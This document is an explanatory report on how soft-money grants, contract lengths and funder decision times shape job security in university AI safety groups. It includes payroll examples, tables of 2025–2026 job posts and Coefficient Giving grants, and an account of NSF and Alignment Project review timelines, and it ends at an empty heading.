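# Grant lengths, soft money and job security in university AI safety groups

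## What is soft money, and which jobs in a university AI safety group depend on it?

Soft money is funding from grants, contracts or gifts that ends on a set date, after which somebody has to win more. Hard money comes from the university's own recurring budget and pays most tenured professors. University AI safety groups, which study how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend and how to limit the harm they might do, run on both. These groups range from one professor with a few students to a centre with members in several departments.

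Universities tie job security to the difference between hard and soft money. The University of Louisville's budget policy *Soft Money* (1976, last revised 2025), for example, counts state funding, tuition fees, some endowment income and a few smaller streams as hard money, and everything else, including gifts, grants and contracts, as soft. Hard money must fund every tenured or tenure-track position there, apart from some older posts. If outside funding for any other academic post ends, the dean and a vice president review the post, and the university must tell people this when it hires them. A donation can still pay for a permanent job if the university invests it and spends only the return.

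### Who works in a group, and who pays them

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, is an example of a large group. *Our People* lists ten professors at four universities, six researchers, seven research fellows (most of them postdocs) and three managers and assistants, besides the centre's PhD students.

The principal investigator, or PI, is the academic who holds a grant, leads the work and hires the people it pays for. In most groups this is a professor on hard money. American computer science professors often draw nine months' salary from the university and add to it from grants over the summer, so when a grant ends they may lose some income and much of their staff, but they keep their job. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to follow people in American biomedical laboratories, and found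 that late grant money pushed out postdocs and graduate students but did not change professors' employment. The researchers attribute this to the professors' long-term, university-backed contracts, which tenured computer scientists also have.

Some PIs lack that protection. Under Stanford School of Medicine's *2.5.C. Funding*, a department can end certain faculty appointments when their outside funding ends. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows* describes jobs at a privately funded German AI institute with an initial term of six years.

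PhD students are funded through a fellowship or studentship in their own name, teaching work for the department, or their supervisor's grant. Applicants to Oxford's TSG Lab can seek a studentship from the university's Technical AI Governance Programme, which the lab describes in *Vacancies* as one of the few routes to full funding in this area at Oxford. A doctorate takes longer than most grants last. Adam Gleave, an alumnus of the Berkeley centre, for example, was a PhD student there from 2017 to 2023. When a supervisor's grant ends, the student usually stays enrolled and the department looks for teaching work or another grant to cover the stipend.

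A postdoc is a researcher who recently earned a doctorate and holds a temporary post, usually for one to three years and nearly always on soft money. In a 2014 article, the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology described the typical arrangement as a one-year agreement that a professor can renew while performance and funds allow, so the post may end when the grant does.

Soft money in AI safety may come from philanthropy or government. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, pays for the job in the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026), which uses the funder's former name, Open Philanthropy. A British public research council pays for the job in King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Mechanism Design for AI Alignment* (2026), which is part of a project that the government's AI institute selected.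 A few postdocs bring their own funding. The University at Albany's *The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* describes a fellowship that provides $80,000 a year for up to three years and a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing, though the fellow must still find a mentor.

Research scientists are non-faculty researchers beyond the postdoc stage, and their work can be much like a professor's. The post in UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) involved leading several projects, mentoring PhD students and setting research directions. It was for one year, with any extension depending on performance and continued funding. A second centre set almost the same condition in UC Berkeley's *Assistant Project Scientist* (2025), for a post on the safety of systems in which many AI agents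 interact. Scientists at this level have usually finished their training, so when the grant ends, they need another grant or another employer.

Engineers and research assistants build software and run experiments, and are mostly paid from project money. The post in the University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) requires only a master's degree, and could be extended past October 2027 if the project passes a review and has funds. TSG Lab occasionally hires assistants for short projects. It expects visiting researchers, who stay for three to twelve months, to bring their own funding.

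Administrators are harder to classify because their pay comes from different sources. A department's own office staff are normally paid from the university budget, while a manager hired by a single centre may depend on that centre's grants and gifts. Others work in a centre but are employed by an outside organisation. The executive assistant to Stuart Russell, the Berkeley centre's best-known professor, is employed by a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. His job depends on the charity's finances and would not necessarily end when a university grant did.

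### From one grant to the next

Most soft-money terms describe what happens around the time a grant ends. For example, in March 2026 King's College London (2026) advertised a postdoc job, funded by an Open Philanthropy grant, detecting signs of deception and other dangerous intentions inside language models. The job is on a fixed-term contract, meaning an employment contract with an end date, and ends on 31 October 2027. Employers often choose the end date of such contracts to match the grant's.

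A renewal is a further grant from the same funder that continues the work. If Coefficient Giving paid for two more years of the King's project from November 2027, the project's leader could offer the postdoc a new contract. If the new money came only in February 2028, the project would have a three-month funding gap, the period between the end of one grant and the arrival of the next. Tham and colleagues found that over 20% of the US National Institutes of Health's main grants that won renewal between 2005 and 2018 had a gap of more than 30 days.

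Bridge funding is short-term money, often from the university, that pays staff during a gap in funding. Bournemouth University's *Reminder about the BU Bridging Fund* describes support, usually for up to three months, for researchers whose next grant is certain but late, among others. Vanderbilt University's *Provost Discovery Bridge Funding Program* provides three to six months of funding to faculty who have had a federal grant terminated or stopped. The University of Oregon scheme that preceded its *Research Resilience Bridge Funding Support Program* paid research staff while a likely federal grant was running late. A group that relies on philanthropy would get nothing from Vanderbilt's scheme or Oregon's older one, because both are tied to federal grants. This is a real limit for AI safety groups, since the field depends heavily on one foundation.

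A no-cost extension is permission to spend a grant's remaining money after its end date, with no new money added. A group with $30,000 left in June could use an extension to keep a postdoc through the autumn. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) lets a university approve one such extension itself, for up to 12 months, if the original work needs more time (*Request a Change to Your Award*). Longer extensions need NSF's consent, and NSF will not extend a grant with a zero balance.

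The last term, "funding cliff", means the end of a large share of a group's money with nothing in place to replace it. For example, a centre faces a funding cliff if one donor provides four-fifths of its budget and that gift will run out with no new funding arranged.

### A payroll in month 25

Suppose a group has one professor, two postdocs, one research scientist and two PhD students. A two-year grant pays both postdocs, the research scientist and one of the students. The other student has a five-year fellowship. The salaries below are round numbers. The postdocs' pay is within UC Berkeley's minimum scale of $69,073 to $79,881 (*Postdoctoral Employee*, 2026), and the research scientist's is within the range that Berkeley's AI safety centre advertised.

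| Person | Salary per year | Source | Month 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | $200,000 | University budget | Continues |
| Postdoc A | $75,000 | Two-year grant | Stops |
| Postdoc B | $75,000 | Two-year grant | Stops |
| Research scientist | $140,000 | Two-year grant | Stops |
| PhD student A | $40,000 | Five-year fellowship | Continues |
| PhD student B | $40,000 | Two-year grant | Stops, unless the department steps in |

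The group's payroll is $570,000 a year, before benefits and overheads. The grant pays $330,000 of it, or 58%. On the first day of month 25, four of the six people have no source of pay, which leaves a professor and one student. Student B will probably find teaching work, but the two postdocs and the research scientist don't have that fallback.

If postdoc B arrived six months late because hiring was slow, the grant would have $37,500 left at the end of month 24. With a no-cost extension, the group could keep postdoc B for another six months or pay all four people for about six weeks. Three months of bridge funding for all four would cost $82,500. A group that filled every post on the first day would have no balance to extend, so under this system slow hiring gives a group slightly more security at the end of the grant.

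### What groups advertise

Fourteen posts from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of real terms, though they are a sample rather than a survey. Nine are British, including six at Oxford. The Oxford posts include the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk (Oxford AI Governance Initiative)* (2026) and *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026), and two from the Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies* on a grant-funded project about how countries could check one another's compliance with future AI agreements. The University of Cambridge sought a researcher on safety and ethics in public administration. Outside Britain, the sample includes Carnegie Mellon University's *Postdoctoral Research Opportunity on AI Safety*, the University of Pennsylvania's *Postdoctoral Researcher in the Mathematical Foundations of AI*, which is about alignment, and, from Bonn, the mAI Alignment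 Lab's *Full-Time Research Assistant Position (E13, 100%) in Reasoning Models and AI Safety*.

| Employer | Post | Length | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | Research associate, AI safety in public bodies | Up to 9 months at first | £36,924–£45,163 |
| UC Berkeley | Research scientist, AI safety | 1 year; more if funding allows | $124,200–$156,000 |
| UC Berkeley | Project scientist, multi-agent safety | 1 year; more if funding allows | $97,000–$121,800 |
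| University of Pennsylvania | Postdoc, alignment theory | 1 year; more if funding allows | No figure |
| mAI Alignment Lab | Research assistant, scalable oversight | 12 months; PhD funding if money allows | German public scale E13 |
| University of Oxford | Senior researcher, interpretability | 1 year; possible second year | £49,119–£58,265 |
| University of Oxford | Research assistant, AI safety | To 1 October 2027, about 13 months; more if funding allows | £35,681–£39,424 |
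| King's College London | Postdoc, monitoring of language models | To 31 October 2027, about 19 months | £45,031–£63,350 |
| University of Oxford | Postdoc, AI security | To 31 December 2027, about 22 months; more if funding allows | £39,424–£47,779 |
| King's College London | Postdoc, mechanism design for alignment | To 29 February 2028, 18 to 23 months; more if funding allows | £45,031–£52,514 |
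| University of Oxford | Postdoc, AI and risk | 2 years | £49,119–£58,265 |
| Oxford Martin School | Postdoc, AI verification | 2 years | £40,178–£48,700 |
| Oxford Martin School | Senior postdoc, AI verification | 2 years | £50,067–£59,396 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Postdoc, AI safety | 2 years | No figure |

None of these contracts is longer than two years, and six last a year or less. Senior posts do not seem to come with longer contracts, since the two best-paid American posts are one-year jobs. In half of the sample, the employer made any extension depend on funding.

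Four of the posts end on a fixed date, regardless of when the person starts. On the King's alignment project, someone who started in April 2026 would get 23 months, while someone who started on 1 September, the latest date allowed, would get 18.

### What the law does about repeated contracts

In Britain, under the Fixed-term Employees Regulations of 2002, an employee who has spent four years with the same employer on successive fixed-term contracts becomes permanent, unless the employer has an objective reason for setting another end date. With contracts of the lengths in the table, reaching four years takes at least two full contracts in a row, and often three. A permanent employee's salary can still depend on soft money, and when the grant ends the university can make them redundant, though it has to follow a proper process and owes redundancy pay after two years' service. Universities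 can also decline to renew fixed-term contracts as a matter of policy, as Oxford's philosophy faculty did with the last staff of the Future of Humanity Institute.

Germany has a separate law for academics, which allows fixed-term contracts for up to six years before the doctorate and normally six more after it, as long as the researcher is working towards a further qualification. It also lets a university tie a contract to outside project money, with no maximum duration. In August 2026 the federal government's bill to modernise these rules, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Befristungsrechts im Wissenschaftsbereich* (2026), proposed that first contracts last at least three years before the doctorate and two years after it, because contracts of under a year were still common.

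Those minimums apply only to the qualification contracts. A contract on outside money should match the approved length of the project, so a lab with a one-year grant could keep offering one-year jobs. The bill does add one protection for staff on grants, whose contracts would now also be extended by time lost to parental leave or caring. The Bundestag, the German parliament, passed the reform in November 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Mindestlaufzeiten für Forscher-Verträge*, 2026). Members had a committee's version before them (Hausding, *Reform des Befristungsrechts in der Wissenschaft*, 2026), so details may differ from the August text.

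No US federal statute limits how many consecutive fixed-term contracts a university may offer, or turns them into a permanent job. Protection comes from university policy and from unions; both Berkeley research posts, for example, fall under a union contract. At many American institutions, staff with longer service also get more notice and a right to interview for other jobs, but ASBMB warned that personnel departments treat postdocs as temporary trainees.

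## How long do grants to university AI safety groups last?

Recent calls for AI safety proposals offer between four months and three years of funding. A few centres have had five or ten years of funding from a single grant, but grants that long are rare in any field.

### The usual length of a university grant

The median grant to a large American research university was worth $300,000 and lasted three years, according to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023). The paper covers grants made between 2000 and 2012 to about 150 of the universities with the largest research budgets, using Dimensions, a database that combines the public records of 233 American funders. Grants of more than six years were very rare. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, pays for at most five years at a time.

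A grant of $300,000 over three years provides $100,000 a year, which is roughly the cost of one postdoc at Berkeley, including benefits. A group with several staff therefore needs either one much larger grant or several of this size, which will probably end on different dates.

Longer grants also tend to be larger, with each extra year associated with about $500,000 more in total funding. Fewer than 1.5% of grants both lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million. A professor who wanted a modest grant to employ one research scientist for eight years would have found very few available.

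Most of the research funding that professors expect to have isn't guaranteed. Myers and Tham surveyed 4,175 professors in 2022 and 2023, and on average they had $431,000 guaranteed for the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000. A professor in that position can't promise anyone a five-year job, even though they can plan five years of research.

These figures may not apply well to AI safety, because the grants are old and come from every field, and the database has little on money from companies. Myers and Tham also measured the length of each grant after the fact, so their three-year figure may include extensions, while funders' calls give the length planned at the start.

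### What AI safety funders offer

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research through its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It expected grants for a single project, including salaries, to last between six months and two years. New professors could also apply for a start-up package for their lab, but the call didn't say how long this would last. General support, which an organisation can use to keep staff between projects, was for research organisations outside universities. A separate Coefficient Giving call, on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, gave the same range for project length.

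The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project, a coalition of public, corporate and philanthropic funders. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended lengths of 6 to 24 months in general and 4 to 6 months for projects that the institute funded directly, though the shorter range was not a strict limit.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offers grants of up to three years through its trustworthy AI programme. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) gives the same maximum for a Schmidt pilot programme on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Schmidt also joined Google DeepMind and others in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, which had a two-year limit.

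Unlike grants to groups, fellowships support one named person. The University at Albany's notice for the Vitalik Buterin fellowship lists a term of up to three years, but the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* does not state a length.

| Funder and programme | Length | Size | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | 6 months to 2 years for a single project | $50,000–$5 million, all grant types | April 2025 |
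| Alignment Project, general | 6–24 months | £50,000–£1 million | September 2025 |
| Alignment Project, paid directly by the UK AI Security Institute | 4–6 months | £50,000–£1 million | September 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute, postdoctoral fellowship | Up to 3 years | $80,000 a year, plus a $10,000 fund | January 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI, tier 1 | 1–3 years | Up to $1 million | May 2026 |
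| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI, tier 2 | 1–3 years | $1 million–$5 million or more | May 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot | 1–3 years | $300,000–$1 million | May 2026 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and others | 1–2 years | Up to $1 million | August 2026 |

The median grant length for American universities in general is three years. That is the maximum in Schmidt's calls, and it is longer than a standard project under Coefficient Giving's call or the Alignment Project. Schmidt's trustworthy AI programme has the same three-year limit for a $500,000 project and a $5 million one, so a group with the larger award can employ more people but not for longer.

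NSF offers longer grants through some of its general programmes. Its CAREER awards, for junior faculty in any science, last five years, and a professor who works on AI safety can compete for one.

Myers and Tham suggest two general reasons for short grants. Funders may want to see early results before they put more money into a risky project, and their budgets or rules may stop them from making long commitments. AI safety grants are also short because AI advances so quickly. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call that the record for the most capable AI system might be broken several times that year, perhaps only weeks apart. An experiment on one year's models can look dated by the next, so a two-year project is sensible for that kind of work.

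Short grants are a less sensible way to pay for people. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants its money could cover a PhD student's work on the project, but not a full four-year doctorate. A student who starts on a two-year grant needs a second source of money by the halfway point. The institute also expected applicants to fit recruitment into the project's timeline. On a six-month project, a group that spends three months finding a postdoc can offer them only three months of work, unless the institute agrees to a later start.

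### What happens to the programme matters too

A two-year grant is worth more to staff if the same funder is likely to offer another. The Alignment Project's first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, or about £450,000 each on average. In February 2026 the British government said that a second round would open that summer, according to a copy of its announcement on Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. But by August applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, although the institute expected to run other academic grants.

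A one-year project that began in March 2026 ends in March 2027, and to keep the same people, its PI will have to find a different programme, probably with different priorities. The Future of Life Institute has also paused its fellowships. It took no applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsidered the programme, and it gave no date for resuming them.

Some grants are also less certain than their stated length suggests. Schmidt Sciences pays for large multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts or grants, according to its Q&A for the multi-agent call. Later years depend on progress, among other things, and are "not assured". A PI with a two-year, $600,000 award might therefore have $300,000 secured and a good chance of getting the rest.

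One applicant asked whether this meant a group could offer only one-year contracts. Schmidt answered that it can pay several years in advance for particular postdocs and other critical scientific posts if the university requires the money before it hires. As a result, a postdoc at a university with strict rules may get a two-year contract, while one on the same kind of award at a more relaxed university gets one year at a time. Schmidt asks for evidence of the rule, so PIs may want to find out whether their university has one.

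Schmidt says annual payments let it adapt quickly when circumstances change. A funder that can stop after a year may also be more willing to back an unusual idea. But the staff carry much of the risk, because a postdoc may lose a year's salary if the funder stops paying after an experiment fails for good scientific reasons.

A grant can also end early because the lead researcher moves to another university. The UK AI Security Institute's agreement is with the university and ends if this happens. Coefficient Giving was more flexible with Chaowei Xiao. In August 2022 it began funding his research on robust machine learning at Arizona State University with a three-year grant of $200,000. He had moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison by March 2024, and the remaining $180,707 went with him, as Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* records. Good Ventures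 is a foundation that pays for many of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends. Xiao had about 90% of the money left more than halfway through the grant, so a grant's length can also be a poor guide to how quickly a group spends it.

### Coefficient Giving's grants to universities

The table below lists fifteen AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving has awarded to universities and whose length is stated in a public record. One was for two years, twelve were for three, and two were for five, both to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

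Most of the records are on the funder's website or Good Ventures' website. Two, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* and *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*, are copies on Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records. The newest record is Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, from May 2025.

| University | Lead researcher or centre | Length | Amount | Record |
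|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Center for Human-Compatible AI, supplement | 2 years | $200,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Arizona State | Chaowei Xiao | 3 years | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | 3 years | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Tübingen | Matthias Hein | 3 years | $300,000 | Good Ventures |
| Southern California | Robin Jia | 3 years | $320,000 | Open Philanthropy |
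| UC Berkeley | Dawn Song | 3 years | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | 3 years | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | 3 years | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Shibani Santurkar | 3 years | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | 3 years | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | 3 years | $1,111,000 | Longterm Wiki |
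| MIT | Aleksander Madry | 3 years | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt, computing | 3 years | $2,587,634 | Good Ventures |
| UC Berkeley | Center for Human-Compatible AI, launch | 5 years | $5,555,550 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | Center for Human-Compatible AI, renewal | 5 years | $11,955,246 | Open Philanthropy |

The sample can't show how common each length is, because ten of the twelve three-year grants came from a search for the phrase "over three years", and there was no matching search for other lengths. All ten fund work on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems work reliably even when someone is trying to make them fail. They may reflect one round of grantmaking more than a general policy.

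Many other grants have no stated length. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records a gift of $775,000 in February 2025, but not how long the lab has to spend it. A grant list from Open Philanthropy includes $5,423,018 for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and $885,000 for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin, also without lengths. The Oxford initiative has advertised a two-year postdoc contract, but the grant may last longer than that.

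The sample is more useful for judging grant size. The median three-year grant is worth about $330,000, close to the $300,000 that Myers and Tham found for American universities generally, though after inflation it buys less than $300,000 did in the period they studied. For a typical professor in the table, philanthropic money for AI safety looked like an ordinary academic grant, enough to support about one researcher for three years.

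There is too little evidence to conclude that Coefficient Giving's grants have become shorter. These projects had three years and the expected maximum in the 2025 call was two, but the table includes only one grant from after 2022. That grant runs for three years and pays for computing for Steinhardt's lab rather than salaries.

### Ten years at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI was funded for much longer than these professors. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre under Stuart Russell. It believed long-term support would make it easier for him to recruit.

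The grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that the centre, if fully funded, could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later. He had around $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from a US defence research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but he had already committed most of that money or soon would. He had also applied for a large NSF grant, but Open Philanthropy didn't wait for the result because competition was strong and the NSF's decision was at least months away.

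The funder committed to five years even though it was quite unsure that the centre would succeed. It forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. With annual gifts, those doubts would have put the staff's jobs in question every year.

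Open Philanthropy then made shorter grants for particular groups of people. One added $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs. Another gave $250,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that employs some people who work with the centre, to hire machine learning engineers "temporarily or permanently". Professors and students had said that the centre needed more engineering support.

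Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* records a further grant to the charity of $705,000 over two years, which funded the machine learning researchers on the charity's payroll for only one year. Interns depended on short grants too. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* describes $1,050,000 over two years for their stipends, software and computing.

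The main renewal came in 2021, the year the first grant ended, so the centre probably avoided a long funding gap. Open Philanthropy recommended $11,955,246 over another five years to expand research and student training, averaging $2.4 million a year, more than twice the first grant's yearly average. The two grants total $17.5 million over about a decade.

Even so, few of the centre's staff would have had five years of the main grant ahead of them when they arrived. A postdoc who started in the autumn of 2021 could expect it to outlast a three-year post, but one who started in the autumn of 2025 had perhaps a year before it ended.

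The second grant's term ends in about 2026, and it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving has agreed to a third. The centre was still recruiting in 2026, when it advertised the one-year research scientist post described earlier. Coefficient Giving has also given money to Berkeley labs separately, including $775,000 to the InterACT Lab, led by Anca Dragan, a professor who helped to start the centre. Such funding may keep some of the same research going, but it doesn't necessarily pay the centre's own staff.

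At the round salaries in the earlier payroll example, the centre's six researchers and seven research fellows would earn roughly $1.4 million a year in total, before benefits. The second grant could have covered all of that and left $1 million a year for students and other costs. If no funding of similar size replaced the grant when it ended, the centre's funding would drop sharply, but not all thirteen jobs would be at risk, because the centre has other funders and some fellows may bring their own money.

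### The ten-year Leverhulme grant

The Leverhulme Trust made an even longer grant, £10 million over ten years, to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened at the University of Cambridge in 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Russell led the Berkeley part, and his $1.5 million from the trust appears to have been Berkeley's share.

Myers and Tham rarely found grants of this kind in America. Russell's part provided about $150,000 a year, enough for a postdoc and perhaps a PhD student. Coefficient Giving's first grant to his centre averaged seven times as much per year but lasted half as long. Russell could use the larger grant to build a centre and the smaller one to give a few people more security. A group that had to choose between them would have to trade the number of jobs against how long they last.

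With a ten-year grant, a centre can employ a postdoc for three years, promote them and keep them for several more without renewing its main funding. The university also has time to decide whether to put its own money into the work. Cambridge brought the Leverhulme centre into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023, which gave it a more permanent place in the university, though not necessarily hard money for its researchers.

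The Leverhulme grant and the Berkeley centre's second grant both reach the end of their planned terms in about 2026, and it is unclear who will pay the Cambridge researchers afterwards. Someone who joined in the tenth year of the Leverhulme grant had at most a year left on it.

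## How quickly do funders decide, and how does that affect hiring?

Specialist AI safety funders aim to decide within about two to four months after a professor submits the first form. The NSF took six and a half months on average in its 2025 fiscal year, and successful applicants can wait much longer for the money. Universities also hire slowly, whoever is paying, so even if a short grant is approved quickly, it can have only a few months left when a new postdoc starts.

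### A fast application: Coefficient Giving

Applicants to Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical AI safety research first submitted a 300-word outline. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, expected to respond within two weeks. It reviewed outlines as they arrived, so professors who applied early got an answer sooner.

If the funder liked an outline, it asked for a full proposal with a research plan, a timeline and a budget. It suggested that applicants send this within six weeks, and it tried to decide about two months after that. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. For a larger one, staff wanted to discuss their main doubts with the applicant first.

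A professor who sent an outline on 10 February 2025 could therefore expect a reply by 24 February, send the proposal by 7 April and have a decision in early June. The process would take just under four months, or about three if the professor wrote the proposal in two weeks.

The university would still have to wait for the money while Open Philanthropy completed legal checks and agreed with the university on how to send the grant. Reaching agreement could be awkward because Open Philanthropy limited overheads, the share a university takes for buildings and administration, to 10% of a project's direct costs. Some universities waive overheads on gifts, so the funder was willing to pay through a university's gift office. Open Philanthropy set no target for how long this stage would take.

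The other times were also targets, and they depended on when a professor applied. After the April deadline, Open Philanthropy warned that it would answer outlines more slowly because most of its staff had moved on to later stages of the call. It also expected to become more selective over the summer. For its separate call on AI governance, it aimed to answer outlines within three weeks.

### A federal application: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

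NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme funded research on making AI systems safe enough to use where failures are dangerous. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures provided part of the money, which NSF awarded on a federal timetable.

NSF's 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two annual rounds. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Both time limits were longer than the two years Coefficient Giving later expected for a single project.

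NSF published the call on 27 February 2023, with a first deadline of 26 May. There was no outline stage, so every applicant wrote a full proposal, with up to 15 pages on the project. NSF would return a proposal without review if a required section was missing.

After the deadline, an NSF programme officer, who is a scientist or engineer, sends each proposal to outside experts, usually three to ten of them. They write separate reviews, meet as a panel, or do both. The officer considers the reviews and any panel discussion, then advises a division director to fund or reject the proposal.

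If the director approves an award, the proposal goes to NSF's grants office, which checks the budget and the university's compliance with federal rules. The university doesn't have a grant until an NSF grants officer signs it. NSF warns that anyone who commits to hiring staff before then does so at their own risk.

NSF announced the first awards on 31 October 2023, according to a copy of the notice (NSF, 2023). This was five months after the deadline and eight months after the call came out. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000, although several split their money between two or three universities. Some grants may have started before the announcement.

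NSF ran the review and chose the winners, though Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe and read the experts' anonymised comments. NSF also excluded research on protecting AI systems from adversaries, the subject of most of Coefficient Giving's three-year university grants. Many of the winning projects were about robots, vehicles or power systems. Two, led from Harvard and UCLA, were about generative AI, so a group working on language models could compete, but the programme suited engineers working on physical systems better.

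The second and last deadline for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was in January 2024, and NSF now describes the programme as archived. A three-year grant that began in autumn 2023 would have ended in autumn 2026, with no new round for the group to enter. The PI could ask for a no-cost extension or apply to one of NSF's general programmes, where AI safety proposals compete with those from the rest of computer science.

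### Why NSF takes longer

NSF's average time from receiving a complete proposal to announcing a decision rose from 5.87 months in the 2024 financial year to 6.49 months in 2025, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. The share of proposals it decided within 182 days fell from 66% to 55%. Its target for 2026 and 2027 is an average of six months.

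These figures cover rejections as well as awards, and they leave out the grants office's work after the decision. The wait for money can be much longer. In *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal (2026) quotes an official at one university where proposals under review had waited 207 days on average, and those that NSF had selected for awards had waited 395 days. Agarwal works for the Association of American Universities, which campaigns for federal research funding. The official's university may be an extreme case, but a PI there would have to plan for more than a year between applying and hiring.

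Fixed deadlines are one cause of delay. A professor who missed the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems deadline in May 2023 had to wait nearly eight months, until January 2024, to apply. Professors could apply to Coefficient Giving's call at any time before its final deadline.

NSF also has to find outside experts who have time to review and no conflict of interest. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reports that this is hard in small research communities and in fields where the technology is developing rapidly. AI safety is both, and many of its experts have worked together, so NSF may struggle more than usual to find reviewers who are independent of the applicant.

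Annual budgets also cause delays. Congress funds NSF one financial year at a time, and the agency is supposed to commit most of the money by 30 September. When the government shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025, NSF cancelled review panels and built up a backlog, according to an NSF staff memo (2025). Panels restarted on 8 December, so a proposal due for discussion in early October could have been delayed by two months.

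By February 2026, NSF had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier to clear the backlog, according to Cobb. Agarwal reports that by early July its computing directorate, which funds much of the agency's AI research, had made 474 grants that financial year, compared with an average of 838 by the same point in 2021 to 2024.

NSF was still more than $1 billion behind on grants in late September, according to Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026). In October, the New York Times reported that the agency had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds*, 2026).

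PIs can rely less on a favourable funding decision when hiring than they used to. In a case Agarwal describes, NSF told a researcher that two proposals would be funded in spring 2025. The grants never came, and the researcher had to let go of a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member. The case is from outside AI safety, but an AI safety PI who relied on the same kind of assurance would be in the same position.

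### What the extra months buy

Federal applicants get more outside scrutiny. According to its *FY 2027 Budget Request*, NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals in the 2025 financial year and collected 197,242 reviews, or about 4.5 per proposal. Applicants receive the full reviews without the reviewers' names, so a professor whose proposal is rejected can improve it and try again. The Alignment Project gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback.

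It is less clear that the extra reviews lead to better choices. In December 2025 NSF reduced its minimum from three reviews to two, one of which can come from its own staff if outside reviewers are hard to find. It also let programme officers recommend strong proposals without a panel discussion. NSF argued in its memo that programme officers generally know enough to decide without the usual three reviews. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reports that some critics think the agency may now be worse at finding the best proposals. If the changes work, federal review will become faster and a little more like a foundation's.

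The longer awards are a clearer benefit for staff. NSF also prefers standard grants, which commit the full amount at the start, to continuing grants, which it pays in instalments from later years' budgets. With a three-year standard grant, a PI can offer a three-year contract with more confidence than on an award like Schmidt Sciences', where the funder decides on each year's payment separately. But each standard grant uses more of the current year's budget, so fewer groups can win one. The federal government's cancellations of existing grants in 2025 and 2026 have also made a full commitment less reliable.

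However, a funder can offer long grants without a slow process. Coefficient Giving decided to fund Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI for five years without waiting for NSF's decision on the same centre. The Alignment Project's timetable shows that expert review can also take less than six months.

### The Alignment Project's ten-week timetable

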